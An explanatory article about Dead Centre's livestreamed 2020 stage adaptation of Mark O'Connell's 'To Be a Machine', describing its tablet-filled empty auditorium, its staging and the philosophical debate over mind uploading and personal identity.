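# To Be a Machine (Version 1.0): Dead Centre's stage adaptation of Mark O'Connell's book on transhumanism

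## The book, the theatre company and the 2020 premiere

*To Be a Machine (Version 1.0)* is a solo theatre piece that the Dublin company Dead Centre and the Irish writer Mark O'Connell made for the 2020 Dublin Theatre Festival. It adapts O'Connell's non-fiction book about people who hope to escape death through technology. The actor Jack Gleeson performed it in the empty auditorium of Project Arts Centre, a Dublin arts venue, while the audience watched a livestream at home. Ticket holders had to send in recordings of their faces, which the company played on tablets in the theatre seats. Dead Centre dates the premiere to 1 October 2020. The venue's listing, *To Be a Machine (Version 1.0)* (Project Arts Centre, 2020), gives 30 September as the first date, but that was a preview, as Mahon (2020) reported in *In Latest Show, Dead Centre Theatre Company Problematises the Body*. The main run was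 on 1–3 and 6–10 October.

### O'Connell's book

O'Connell published *To Be a Machine* in 2017. He reported it by going to lectures, visiting companies and laboratories, and letting the people he met explain what they wanted. Most of them identify with transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, including death. "They want to never die," he said in an interview, The Millions' *Mark O’Connell Doesn’t Want to Be a Cyborg*. In his opening chapter, which appears in BBC Science Focus' *What does it mean to be a machine?*, O'Connell writes that they think people can and should abolish ageing as a cause of death, improve their bodies and minds with technology, and eventually merge with machines.

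O'Connell had known about transhumanism for most of a decade before the birth of his son made him preoccupied with it. Sitting in a Dublin maternity ward, frightened by the infant's fragility, he thought that there ought to be a better system than this. He then read a newspaper, which made him feel worse. His wife said she was not sure she would have had the boy if she had known how much she would love him. *Lives of the Immortalists*, a review in The New Atlantis, calls the birth "a touchingly opposite event" to find at the start of a book whose first line is about endings. O'Connell later told Henderson, in *The best books on Transhumanism*, that writing about the movement both distracted him from his anxieties about mortality and let him deal with them.

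"I am not a transhumanist," O'Connell writes in the first chapter. He admits to a basic sympathy with the movement's premise that human existence as we receive it is a "suboptimal system", but the remedy worries him. Yang, in *Where We Die Together in Real Time*, highlights the passage where O'Connell fears that liberation from biology would really be "a final and total enslavement to technology". O'Connell finds that the movement rests on a view of human beings as devices with a duty to become better devices, and he wants to know what thinking that way does to a person.

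Readers have disagreed a little about O'Connell's own view of transhumanism. The 4Columns reviewer saw bemusement and distaste, but also a writer who took his subjects' hopes and fears entirely seriously. Trinity News's reviewer thought he never got past "non-committal ambivalence". That criticism fits the book better than it fits O'Connell himself, who told Henderson that if transhumanism is the future, which he called a big if, then it is a "pretty nightmarish set of scenarios", because the rich would get the enhancements and existing inequalities would grow. He added that he had not been explicit about this in the book. He is less interested in prediction than in transhumanism as an extreme metaphor, a phrase he takes from the novelist J. G. Ballard, for the old fear of death and the present direction of capitalism.

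The book won the 2018 Wellcome Book Prize, a £30,000 award for writing about health and medicine. Edmund de Waal, the chair of judges, called it "passionate, entertaining and cogent" (*Mark O’Connell wins £30,000 Wellcome Book Prize for ‘To Be a Machine’*, The Irish Times, 2018).

### The transhumanists' proposals

The show uses some of the book's vocabulary, including "mind uploading". This is the proposed transfer, not yet achieved, of a person's mind from the brain to a computer, where it would go on existing, in O'Connell's phrase, "eternally as code".

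Cryonics is the storage of a dead person's body or head at very low temperature in the hope of later revival. O'Connell visited the Alcor Life Extension Foundation in Arizona, which offers this service and often keeps only the head. *Grief Machines* (Walsh, 2021) quotes Alcor's description of its work as "pausing the dying process". The philosopher Max More, a prominent advocate of cryonics, wrote "A Letter to Mother Nature", the manifesto that O'Connell found the clearest statement of transhumanist principles. In it, More thanks nature for her mostly solid work, complains about the defects, and proposes seven amendments to "the human constitution", starting with an end to ageing and death.

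Biohacking means do-it-yourself alteration of one's own body. The book's main example is Tim Cannon, who, according to The Theatre Times, has put heat sensors and magnets into his body to try to become a cyborg. The Singularity is a predicted time when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes hard to foresee. Its best-known proponent, the inventor and Google engineer Ray Kurzweil, predicts it for 2045. O'Connell asked Kurzweil for an interview but did not get one. He reads Kurzweil's work as religious mysticism.

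### Dead Centre

Bush Moukarzel and Ben Kidd, who direct all of Dead Centre's work together, met in the drama society at the University of Nottingham. Moukarzel then moved to Dublin to study psychoanalysis at Trinity College and acted for some years with Pan Pan, an experimental company there. In 2012 he wrote a solo show for himself, *Souvenir*, based on Proust, and asked Kidd to come over from London. Both say Kidd's job was to point the lights in the right direction, but they ended up directing the show together, and the company dates from that production.

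Moukarzel gave the clearest account of their aims in an interview with Radosavljević in *Poets of the Digital Age*. Since *Souvenir*, they have tried to adapt material that looks impossible to adapt, and then think about the places where the material doesn't fit. The company has since staged Freud's *The Interpretation of Dreams* in Vienna, and at the time of the interview it was planning a show from Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*. O'Connell's prize-winning book of reportage seems easier to adapt than either because it has a likeable narrator, but it has no plot. Moukarzel told Mahon that with non-fiction "you have to find the dramatic journey".

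The directors also like to take away something that theatre seems to need. *Lippy* (2013) opens as a discussion with the audience after a play that never took place. *Beckett's Room*, which opened at Dublin's Gate Theatre in September 2019, went much further by having no visible actors. It is about Samuel Beckett and his partner Suzanne Dechevaux-Dumesnil in wartime France. The Irish Times' *The play with no performers* describes an empty swivel chair, a typewriter with no hands on the keys and a page that floats in the air, while the audience hears the characters' voices through headphones. Dead Centre calls this "a spectacle of absence" on its page for the show, *Beckett's Room*. Moukarzel wrote for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that the company did without bodies because Beckett would have detested an actor's impersonation of him and because it could not afford the prosthetics.

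He was not sure that *Beckett's Room* had worked, and suggested to Radosavljević that it might be the company's least successful piece, partly because spectators worried about the machinery, which pulled them out of the story. When they spoke on 27 May 2020, a few months into the pandemic, he was already thinking about what to remove next. "Is there necessarily a live event without bodies?" he asked. After removing the actors from *Beckett's Room*, the company would keep an actor in Version 1.0 and remove the audience instead.

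### From planned production to livestream

The directors told Mahon that they had always meant to present a work in progress and develop it further later in the year. The software-style title reflects that plan. They had not first conceived the show as a digital event, and they said the form of this early showing surprised them. Dead Centre calls the piece "an early iteration of a future project", and according to the summary of a later Research Ireland grant, *To Be a Machine (Version 2.0)*, the company "rushed forward" the production in 2020.

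Moukarzel insisted to Mahon that the company had not simply panicked and put something on, and the empty months of the first lockdown gave the directors time to think, so "rushed" needs some qualification. Most of the festival did not have that time. On 18 September, less than a week before the opening, the government announced tighter restrictions in Dublin. According to The University Times' *For Irish Theatre Makers the Show Goes On* (2020), the organisers responded that "some elements of this year's festival will now not be possible". On 23 September they cancelled two shows, moved five online and postponed others. Longstaff (2020), in *The Last Shows Standing*, called the news that "all scheduled in-person events can no longer happen" a devastating blow. O'Rourke (2020), in *Dublin Theatre Festival 2020*, noticed a touch of weariness at the online launch. Dead Centre seems to have had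 a head start on other companies because its show already assumed an absent audience.

When The Theatre Times asked the directors in 2022 why they hadn't just filmed a play, in a friendly article sponsored by the Hong Kong Arts Festival, they said they had no interest in streaming to an invisible public merely because theatres had closed. They were won over by an idea that Kidd described as a "slightly quirky and naive, playful interpretation" of what transhumanists believe. He had explained the reasoning to Mahon before the opening. Transhumanists see the body as a problem to overcome. In 2020 the audience's bodies were literally a problem, because the law kept them out of the building, so the company "made a virtue of that problem" and uploaded the audience. The empty seats, which viewers of an ordinary filmed play would have had to overlook, connected the production to the book.

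Moukarzel and Kidd are not converts to transhumanism, and the project itself did not interest them. They were drawn to what it might feel like to live in a world where people are attempting such things, and to O'Connell's way of making the stranger parts of life funny.

Dead Centre co-produced the show with the festival, with support from the Arts Council, Ireland's public arts funder. Science Gallery Dublin, a Trinity College gallery that combines science and art, helped develop it as part of the European ARTificial Intelligence Lab, a consortium of 13 cultural institutions that explored people's hopes and fears about artificial intelligence. The Austrian organisation Ars Electronica led the consortium from 2018 to 2021, with money from the European Union's Creative Europe programme. Ars Electronica's *Science Gallery Dublin*, the consortium's record of the gallery's activities, lists Version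 1.0 alongside a performance by the French artist Orlan, school workshops, and public discussions of AI and civil liberties.

### The cast and the chapters

Gleeson, who comes from Kinsale in County Cork, was already famous when he performed the show in an empty theatre. He played the hated boy king Joffrey in the television series *Game of Thrones* until 2014. Since then he has worked mainly in theatre, according to the Irish Examiner's *What's Joffrey from Game of Thrones up to these days?* (2020). In Version 1.0 he plays Mark, a character based on O'Connell, and occasionally speaks as himself.

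In the script, Mark's comic reason for needing an actor is that a weak bladder stops him from standing on stage for long. He wonders how vain to be and whether to "upgrade", and, as Yang recounts, he considers Colin Farrell before he gets to Jack Gleeson, the actor speaking the lines. The casting also makes the show's first sentence ambiguous, as Moukarzel likes an opening to be. He had told Radosavljević that the opening line sets the terms between stage and audience, and that the worst opening is a performer who walks on, says "Hi, good to meet you", and means it. Four months later, Mark began Version 1.0 with "Hello, good to meet you." The speaker was an actor playing another man, and the face that viewers saw turned out to be a video on a tablet.

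O'Connell also appears in the show, credited as "Featuring Mark O'Connell as himself", but only as a face on a screen, like his audience. Trinity News's reviewer reports that he unexpectedly replaces Gleeson towards the end as "just another face on an iPad screen", and Walsh describes the two men's heads separating and merging on an iPad. Neither writer says whether O'Connell's face was live or recorded.

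No More Workhorse's *To Be a Machine (Version 1.0)* (2020) confirms that the show is a solo performance, but many people worked on it. O'Connell and Dead Centre share the adaptation credit. Jack Phelan designed the video and directed the technical side. The company also lists a software developer, a camera operator, an assistant stage manager for the iPads, and Dylan Tonge-Jones as "The Arm", a credit it does not explain.

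Trinity News's reviewer says the show uses three chapters of the book but does not name them. They may be the chapters on biohacking, cryonics and uploading, since Walsh describes material from O'Connell's meeting with Cannon and his visit to Alcor, and Musings in Intermissions' *To Be a Machine (Version 1.0) review* (2020) mentions a futurist who expects human minds to move into cloud storage. The count can't be exact, though, because the show also draws on the book's opening chapter. Mark retells the story of Gilgamesh, the Sumerian king who went looking for a cure for death after his friend died, and his last monologue, in Yang's transcription, borrows O'Connell's sentence about humans living "in the wreckage of an imagined splendour". Most likely, the show places three encounters within a frame taken from the first chapter.

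The adaptation leaves out much of the book. O'Connell has a chapter on a robotics contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency, and reviewers of the show mention nothing like it. The show may also give less attention to his newborn son. The critic at Musings in Intermissions complained that Mark has little reason to begin his quest, whereas in the book the maternity ward scene provides one. The adapters may have thought that audiences in October 2020, during the pandemic, needed no explanation for his worry about fragile bodies.

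## What the audience did and saw

A ticket for Version 1.0 cost €12 to €15. To complete the booking, buyers had to record their faces through a phone or computer camera, using a page the festival linked to by email. Project Arts Centre promised this would take about 30 seconds. Buyers then received a second link, to a private stream on the video platform Vimeo at 7.30pm.

No More Workhorse lists three parts to the recording: five seconds of the viewer's face, a clip of the viewer laughing and another of the viewer asleep. According to Radak's *‘Dying … to Connect’* (2023), a close study of the show that draws on the unpublished rehearsal script, Gleeson gave the instructions. The email said that the company would use the clips in the performance but, as Yang recalls, it did not say how. Radak writes that people filmed themselves laughing at a joke. The theatre scholar Barbara Fuchs, whom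 Yang quotes, asked why the performer didn't just tell one, and called the result "a manufactured, fake laugh". Her complaint makes sense only if viewers had to imagine the joke.

The crew then loaded the clips one by one onto iPads, which stood in tiers facing the stage as an audience would. Dunne-Howrie (2021), in *Internet theatre and the historical consciousness of the Covid-19 era*, mentions "dozens of tablets", and no one gives a more exact count. The run sold out even though people watched from home, probably because the company could sell only as many tickets as it had tablets. Moukarzel later told Walsh by email that the company eventually deletes all the clips.

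### The opening

Viewers who logged in early heard soft music and saw white text on a black background, telling them that the last few people were still taking their seats and that headphones would help. The player had a small red "LIVE" sign in the corner, which Yang thought could easily be fake. Walsh was eating dinner at his kitchen table in London. Trinity News's reviewer could still hear the traffic from a shared Dublin flat, where a friend had connected a laptop to the television. The running time was 50 minutes for the 2022 Hong Kong run, according to Tsui in *Online play To Be A Machine, starring Game of Thrones’ Jack Gleeson*.

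Mark's face fills the screen. He greets viewers, admits that he is "just another face on a screen" and guesses that they are "dying to get closer to people". He asks them to forget the laptop and picture him standing on a stage. As he speaks, the camera pulls back to show that the face is a video playing on a tablet. Gleeson, standing beside it, takes over the speech in person and says that this is happening live at Project Arts Centre. Radak suspects that the tablet video is the same one that guided viewers through the upload.

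The first minute of the live show is a recording. This makes what follows easier to believe, because a man standing next to a flat picture of himself looks real by comparison. Yang found the contrast almost enough to prove that the performance was live, but it was also a reminder that the man beside the tablet was himself a picture on a laptop.

Mark says he is nervous because a livestream can go wrong and because he has never been on a stage before, the second reason being a joke for anyone who recognises Gleeson. He agrees with people who call theatre a dying medium, and describes it as "a place where we die together, in real time". Then he looks at his watch and gives the date and time. For Trinity News's reviewer, who watched on a Tuesday, the time was 7:29pm, a minute before the advertised start. Walsh quotes him giving 7 October and 19.40. Yang found the time correct.

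No More Workhorse's critic compared these announcements, which Mark repeats, to a hostage holding up the day's newspaper. The comparison is funny, but it overstates what the announcements prove. The newspaper shows that a photo was not taken before that day, but an actor could record himself saying any date in advance.

Mark says it is great that so many people could come, and the camera turns round to show rows of tablets filling the dark auditorium, each with a face on it. Walsh saw colleagues, some new students and himself. Trinity News's reviewer called it "the aberrant Zoom call of nightmares". Yang and Trinity News both put the first sight of the uploaded audience in the opening minutes. The critic at Musings in Intermissions connects the shot with a biohacker's vision of leaving the body, which would put it later in the show. The camera returns to the tablets several times, so the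 critic was probably describing a later shot.

Mark tells the tablets how good it is to see them "bunched up as if around a campfire". He offers to show viewers what they would have seen from the seats they had paid for, and the picture changes to a view from among the tablets. Trinity News's reviewer saw the view from an off-centre seat at the back, and Mark sympathised. Everyone may have seen the same view, since an ordinary stream sends one picture to all viewers, and Radak writes only that the shot "purports" to match each ticket.

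### Laughter on cue and off it

On page 7 of the rehearsal script, which runs to 21 pages by Radak's page references, Mark makes a joke, and a face on one tablet laughs. He is relieved and says, "Thank God you're here, whoever you are." In Walsh's account, he walks over to a face that has laughed and tells it that he misses it, although they have only just met, and that he had forgotten how it felt to be so close to strangers.

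Later the laughter comes in the wrong place. One face starts, more join in, and Mark protests in vain that this bit wasn't supposed to be funny. The company must have planned this apparent technical fault, because Radak describes it at the 2 October performance and Yang at the one on 10 October. Fuchs, quoted by Radak, points out that canned laughter normally supports the performer by cueing people at home to laugh. Here it undermines Mark, and viewers may be watching themselves laugh at a remark they don't find funny, with no way to stop.

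### The human-or-machine test

Mark keeps looking for assurance that the people watching are not machines. Dunne-Howrie calls what he does next a reversal of the Turing test. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a machine should count as thinking if a questioner, communicating in writing, cannot tell it from a person. In Mark's version the audience has to pass for human, which makes it more like the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors.

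The chat box on Vimeo opens, and Mark asks the audience several questions. One is what they miss most about going to the theatre (page 8 of the script). According to Radak, interval drinks were by far the most common answer. Trinity News's reviewer and a friend typed "sense of community" and found that several people had already given that answer. Mark also sets a sum, reasoning that a machine, unlike a person, would solve it instantly. He then asks viewers how they think they will die. The reply is "alone", which Mark takes as a distinctly human answer because a machine would probably have named a medical condition.

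The chat briefly made Yang feel part of a community. That feeling ended when Mark pointed out that machines can imitate people, which left Yang wondering whether the other names in the chat belonged to real people. At one point Mark asks, "You are still there, aren't you?" The chat closes soon after he starts reading out replies.

Fuchs reports that the witty replies Mark read out were scripted, and Walsh says the same of the reply "alone". Audience members did type messages, but it seems that nothing they typed could change what Mark said next. Radak puts Fuchs's report in a note and leaves it out of the analysis, because the audience probably didn't know. That is fair as a description of how the scene felt, but less fair as an account of what happened, since Radak also counts real-time interaction with the remote audience among the show's main features.

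The test would have been weak even with honest answers. In 2020, a programmer could have made a machine pass the arithmetic question just by having it wait before answering. Yang, writing in 2024, thought that ChatGPT had made Mark's doubt more pressing. A chatbot could now get through the whole scene, since it can write "alone", reminisce about interval drinks, and delay its answer to a sum if told to.

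Mark is delighted all the same. He congratulates one viewer on being human by hugging the tablet that shows the viewer's face. The hug is awkward because the tablet is rigid and his arms strain to fit round it. Walsh, who saw the show after months of restrictions on touching other people, calls this its painful centre. Then the face of the viewer Mark had just picked out as a real person spreads quickly to every tablet in the theatre.

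### Mark, Jack and O'Connell

The scenes drawn from O'Connell's reporting are harder to place in the running order. In one, the camera moves slowly along the rows while the tablets play the sleeping clips and the audience hears O'Connell's description of a cryonics facility. In another, Mark recalls the biohacker Tim Cannon.

Radak also describes an effect in which a screen shows a digital arm lined up almost perfectly with the performer's own. The photograph of it comes from the German-language version at Vienna's Burgtheater in January 2021, with Michael Maertens as Mark. Radak says that version reproduced the Dublin staging exactly apart from the language, so Gleeson presumably performed the effect too. The credit for "The Arm" may refer to it.

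In the second half, it seems, Mark explains why an actor is playing him. He considers Colin Farrell and Domhnall Gleeson for the part, which is presumably why O'Rourke calls the show's star a "third choice". Mark and the actor discuss Mark's weak bladder by email. One line is that nobody would want to wet himself in front of an audience, and the actor then appears to do so. People watching at home don't have this worry, and the actor points out that one of them might be on the toilet at that moment.

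Gleeson then talks about himself. He says that being a celebrity made him feel "lost" and that he took the part on condition that he could play the author and not Jack Gleeson. As he describes wanting to leave that life behind, the iron throne from *Game of Thrones* appears on the screen. It is hard to know how much of this to believe, because the speech is scripted, he has already said in the same script that he has never been on a stage, and the company was using his fame to sell the show.

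Gleeson also tells the audience about meeting O'Connell in a café to prepare for the role. He suggests that acting is a kind of uploading, with the character as the data and the actor as the computer. He holds up a tablet playing a video of O'Connell speaking, and Dunne-Howrie describes Gleeson's face slowly turning into O'Connell's. Dunne-Howrie states that the video was a recording.

### The ending

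Towards the end Mark stops insisting that he is there. He explains the Irish government's lockdown rules and says, "that's why you are not here, and I'm not here either." The black wall behind him turns into a green screen, a plain coloured background that a video editor can replace with any picture. Viewers have to consider that the empty stage they have believed in for most of an hour might have been added behind him.

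The last speech probably combines the introduction to the Gilgamesh story, which Walsh quotes, with the lines Yang quotes about humans who were not supposed to be weak or die. It ends with the campfire image that Mark used at the start of the show to welcome a room full of tablets, but the mood has changed. He now uses it for people who sit so close they almost touch, waiting for a story to begin.

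Accounts of the final moments differ. In Yang's account, Gleeson glances to the side and smiles, and Mark becomes Jack again. Radak, who had the script, describes a bleaker ending, in which the face on the tablet returns and twice repeats the line about "these strange times" while the video starts to skip. By then, Gleeson has slipped away while viewers were looking at his picture. Arcade Fire's song "My Body Is a Cage" plays, and the script closes on a wide shot of the tablet and the uploaded audience, with the words "machines singing to machines". Walsh remembers the audience's heads appearing to sing along. On the television in the Dublin flat, the picture then faded to black.

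The most likely order is the green screen, the speech, the smile, the skipping tablet and the song. If the live Gleeson smiled, the smile has to come before the tablet, because he is gone by the time the song starts. The smiling face may instead have been the one on the tablet, in which case Yang and Radak are describing almost the same moment. The difference matters a little because Yang takes the smile as a return to ordinary bodily life, while the script ends with no living person in view.

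It is also unclear how the audience appeared to sing. Viewers had filmed themselves watching, laughing and sleeping, but nobody had asked them to sing. Either the crew altered the clips, or mouths open in laughter looked like singing once there was music.

### Was Gleeson really performing live?

The opening face, the uploaded audience and O'Connell were all recordings. The company enjoyed keeping people unsure whether Gleeson himself was performing live each night.

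One scene made Yang suspect that the whole stream might be a recording. Mark shrinks the video window to google himself, and for an instant Yang could read a file name at the top ending in .mov, a format for saved video. But a live show can play a saved clip, as this one had done in its first minute, and directors who had planned a laughter fault could easily have planted a file name.

The green screen is weak evidence that the show was prerecorded. It can disguise where an actor is standing, but television weather presenters use one live every day. No More Workhorse's critic reasoned that, with such techniques, the company could have filmed everything weeks earlier, and that the audience had to trust that the performance was live.

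The show also had an apparently real fault. Three days after Walsh saw it, Dead Centre tweeted mid-performance that Project Arts Centre had lost its internet connection, adding, "The future is harder than it looks." If Walsh attended on 7 October, the date in the line he quotes, this happened on the last night. Yang watched that night and mentions no interruption, so the date is doubtful. Walsh suggests that perhaps only a breakdown could prove the show was live, but a lost connection would also have cut off a recording sent from the same building.

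The faces are better evidence that Gleeson performed live. Each performance had a new set of ticket holders, and he walked among their tablets and put his arms round one of them. To fake this with old footage, the company would have had to add new faces every night, including the one on the tablet he held, which would have been much more trouble than having him perform.

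## The case for escaping the body, and the show's answer

The show's case for leaving the body behind comes from three people in O'Connell's book: Cannon, the biohacker; More, the advocate of cryonics; and Kurzweil, who expects human minds to move into computers. Mark certainly names Cannon, because Walsh quotes a line of the script about "Tim", but he may not name the other two. The Theatre Times reports that Gleeson explains More's cryonics lab and Kurzweil's theory of uploading, but its writer may have added the names, and Musings in Intermissions mentions only "one futurist".

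### Upgrading, freezing and uploading

Mark sums up Cannon's position: "Tim's underlying conviction is that humans are already machines. So why not upgrade?" The argument is more persuasive than Cannon's home-made implants might suggest. The Theatre Times points out that they differ little from pacemakers and contraceptive implants, and few people think a pacemaker makes its owner less human. Anyone who accepts pacemakers but rejects Cannon's implants has to say where upgrading should stop. The New Atlantis objects to the premise that humans are machines. Its reviewer argues that transhumanist thinking treats a human being as either an animal or a machine, so a person who wants to be more than an animal has to become a machine. But a heart patient can want a pacemaker without accepting either description.

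Cannon also objects to having a body at all. At the end of his meeting with Mark, he compares himself with transgender people, who he thinks would say that they are trapped in the wrong body. He says, "I'm trapped in the wrong body because I'm trapped in a body." Mark connects this with the phrase "fastened to a dying animal" from W. B. Yeats's poem "Sailing to Byzantium". The comparison with transgender people is shaky, since someone who wants a different body still wants a body. Cannon's complaint also undermines his own programme, because magnets and heat sensors leave him as embodied as before.

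More's proposal is for people who will die before anyone can upload them. Alcor calls a stored head a "cephalon", and More told O'Connell that the process forms "a kind of resinous block". When the book came out, Alcor charged $200,000 for a body and $80,000 for a head, according to Beckman's *The Great Hard Drive in the Sky*. The cheaper option depends on uploading, since the company hopes that future technology will reproduce the data in the brain. The best argument for signing up is that a dead person who has made no arrangements will certainly stay dead, so even a small chance of revival is an improvement. How good this wager is depends on the odds and on what else the money could have done for the living.

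Kurzweil's proposal, mind uploading, offers what Cannon seems to be asking for, a way out of the body altogether.

### The uploading argument

The argument behind this proposal is that a mind is a pattern of information in a brain, that someone with the right equipment could copy that pattern into a computer, and that whatever runs the pattern is the person. In *Your animal life is over. Machine life has begun*, O'Connell (2017) gives a version he calls "a gross oversimplification", which begins by scanning the relevant information in the brain, meaning the neurons, the connections between them and the processing they carry out.

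In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) first asks whether an upload would be conscious. Some philosophers think that only living tissue can be conscious. Others, called functionalists, think that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever they are made of. Chalmers leans towards functionalism, and defends it by imagining that surgeons replace a brain one neuron at a time with artificial parts that do exactly the same job.

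The patient behaves as before throughout and says that nothing has changed. Chalmers sees three possibilities for the patient's consciousness. It could vanish when one particular neuron is replaced, which is hard to believe of so small a change. It could fade gradually, but then the patient would be losing colours or sounds while sincerely insisting that everything was normal. Or it could stay, which Chalmers thinks is by far the most plausible. He concludes that consciousness depends on a system's organisation, not its material.

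A common objection is that a simulated rainstorm is not wet. Chalmers agrees, but adds that a simulated computer is a computer, and he thinks consciousness is like computing in this respect. The weak point is his assumption that perfect replacement parts for neurons are possible. If neurons do something that can't be computed, as he admits they might, the operation can't begin.

The Theatre Times has a different complaint, that these futurists depend on Descartes' 17th-century division between mind and body, but this is only partly right. A functionalist doesn't need a soul or separate mental substance, and a program does nothing without a machine to run it. The uploader does, however, treat the mind as something that could leave this particular body and carry on, and O'Connell's doubts are mostly about that idea.

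Copying the pattern is an engineering problem that is far from solved. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) found complete wiring diagrams only for small animals such as worms and fruit flies. The largest piece of human brain mapped in similar detail was about a cubic millimetre. After a new map of a male fly's nervous system was released in 2026, people online made simulated flies play video games. But in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) stresses that nobody has uploaded a fly, partly because the map leaves out the exact strength of the connections. On cryonics, McKenzie (2026) reports in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* that 334 American doctors gave a median chance of 25.5% that preservation under ideal conditions would keep enough information for revival. Their estimate concerns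 what a brain might retain and is not evidence that anyone can restore it.

### The problem of duplicates

Even if the engineering works and the upload is conscious, it might not be the same person as the original. Chalmers imagines a twin who is identical to him down to the molecule and has the same conscious states. If someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is still dead. Having the same pattern is therefore not enough to make someone the same person, so even if the argument for conscious uploads is sound, it doesn't show that the original person survives.

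He then supposes that a man called Dave is uploaded without any damage to his brain, so that there are now two of them, BioDave and DigiDave. It seems natural that BioDave should keep Dave's possessions and friends, because he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain would make DigiDave Dave. Many people expect the first workable method of uploading to be destructive, with a machine slicing up a frozen brain and recording it layer by layer. If the argument is right, that method would kill the customer and create a different person with his memories.

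Defenders of uploading have several replies. One is that a person continues as their closest successor, so DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave is gone. This makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to somebody else. Another reply, which Chalmers takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit and considers the optimist's best, is that Dave splits and survives as both, though he is strictly identical to neither.

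Chalmers also gives an argument for the optimist. Surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months, and it is hard to say in which month he dies. If he survives that, he should survive the same process over a few hours or a few seconds, and then it seems arbitrary to say that an instant replacement kills him. A pessimist can answer that Dave survives the gradual process because of its intermediate stages, just as a ship remains the same ship when its owner replaces the planks one by one, while a new ship built to the same plans is a different ship.

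Chalmers does not claim to settle this. He is fairly confident that a person would survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate to undergo the destructive kind. Other philosophers are similarly divided. A 2009 survey of 931 philosophers had no question about uploading, but it had one about whether a person would survive a teleporter that destroys the body and builds a duplicate from new matter. Of those surveyed, 38% thought or leaned towards thinking that the person would survive, and 31% that the person would die.

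*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* turns this uncertainty into an objection to the movement. Transhumanists say that uploading is possible because a person is only a pattern. But the paper argues that their strong desire to exist in the future makes sense only if a person is more than a pattern. Transhumanists could reply that the pattern's survival is worth wanting for its own sake, which may be true, but it is a much less appealing prospect than never dying.

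### What the tablets can answer

Version 1.0 responds through its staging, and the scenes that reviewers and scholars describe include nothing like Chalmers's reasoning. Walsh finds that the impossibility of touch becomes more painful when one viewer's face fills every tablet. That moment also illustrates the duplicate problem well, though Walsh doesn't offer that interpretation.

The viewer at home is in BioDave's position. He sees his own face dozens of times and is not tempted to think he is in Dublin. If one of the tablets were him, the others would be him just as much, and switching one off would be a strange kind of injury to him. Yang's description of the uploaded audience as "doubled and canned repetitions" fits this scene especially well.

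As an argument, though, the scene has an unfair advantage, because the original person is always alive and sitting on the sofa, the case in which nearly everyone's instincts favour the body. Destructive uploading would leave no original to object, and gradual uploading would never produce two candidates for being that person.

The sleeping faces bear on cryonics. O'Connell's accompanying description compares Alcor's heads with souls in the Catholic limbo, "a state of suspension, a holding pattern". Cryonics depends on its customers being more like sleepers than corpses, and Chalmers, too, compares reviving a preserved brain to waking someone from a long coma. The faces in the theatre look peaceful enough, but a clip can only stop or start again. The comparison is also unfair to Alcor, because these sleepers were awake when they filmed themselves and are awake now as they watch. Neither the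 scene nor these comparisons help establish whether a frozen brain keeps its information. Walsh takes the scene to be about screens as much as freezers, and wonders whether screens are "suspension pens" for kinds of social life that have already died.

The laughing clips fail most obviously as substitutes for people. Trinity News's reviewer found them eerie and thought they did little to reproduce real human reactions. This would not trouble a supporter of mind uploading. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the causes of behaviour inside the brain, from a simulation, which only has to match the behaviour. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. A diary contains far too little information to determine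 the state of the writer's brain.

A clip of a person laughing for a few seconds holds even less, and it isn't a simulation in this sense either, since the laugh is the same whatever Mark has just said. A photograph of a clock doesn't tell the time, but that doesn't mean a clockmaker can't build a second clock. The tablets show vividly what a poor stand-in lacks, but they don't refute uploading, because the company copied only faces and nobody proposed that a face was the pattern to be uploaded.

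The show makes a stronger case against a less ambitious version of the idea, in which a person is copied from their data. O'Connell's book profiles the Terasem Movement Foundation, an American organisation led by Martine Rothblatt. According to Walsh, it keeps thousands of "mind clones" assembled from people's personal and biological data, which the show "superficially replicates". Terasem's best-known creation is Bina48, a talking robot bust whose software is based on the thoughts and memories of Rothblatt's wife, Bina. The artist Stephanie Dinkins, who began recording conversations with the robot in 2014, found that it knew little about Black women's history, although Bina Rothblatt is a Black woman. An audience that has just watched itself laugh at nothing will see that a large collection of somebody's data can still leave out much of what she would know.

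Even here, Chalmers thinks a superintelligent machine might be able to rebuild a person from brain scans, writings, extensive video and the testimony of friends. Half a minute of video from a Dublin ticket holder would give such a machine little to work with. Chalmers himself plans to keep writing about uploading, in the hope that somebody in the future will reconstruct him to prove him wrong.

The failed hug raises a separate question, whether life without a body would be worth having. An engineer could reasonably blame the tablet for the hug, since Chalmers's imagined uploads have artificial or virtual limbs and could presumably hug each other. But that doesn't help Cannon, who objects to having a body at all. By October 2020, viewers had spent months knowing other people mainly as faces, and many of them probably disliked it. O'Connell reacts the same way in Next Big Idea Club's *Would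 You Become a Computer If It Meant You Could Live Forever?*, where he says he could relate to much of transhumanism, but not to the ambition to float through the universe without flesh, gathering knowledge: "You might as well be dead, you know?" This is the best part of the show's answer, because it doesn't depend on whether the clips are good copies and would apply even to a perfect upload that had no body.

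### Grief, ambivalence and indifference

Walsh thinks the show presents transhumanism as a form of mourning that has gone wrong. In this reading, its optimism about longer life hides an "unresolved grief for the inevitability of death", which its followers deny, postpone and hand over to machines. The clearest support for this comes late in the show, when Gleeson says that people have always told stories about "the desire to escape our human bodies" and gives the example of Gilgamesh, grieving for his friend Enkidu. The critic at Musings in Intermissions thought this scene summed up the play best, and took from it the idea that storytelling is a kind of uploading.

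Walsh's other evidence comes from hospitals. A photograph that circulated online in 2020 showed a room full of iPads in an American hospital, where staff used them to connect dying patients with relatives who could not visit. Walsh found it eerily similar to the auditorium in Version 1.0. He also cites an article by Lauren Collins about her father's death. Her mother and brother held a phone to his ear so she could talk to him, but he didn't respond, and they couldn't tell when she had finished.

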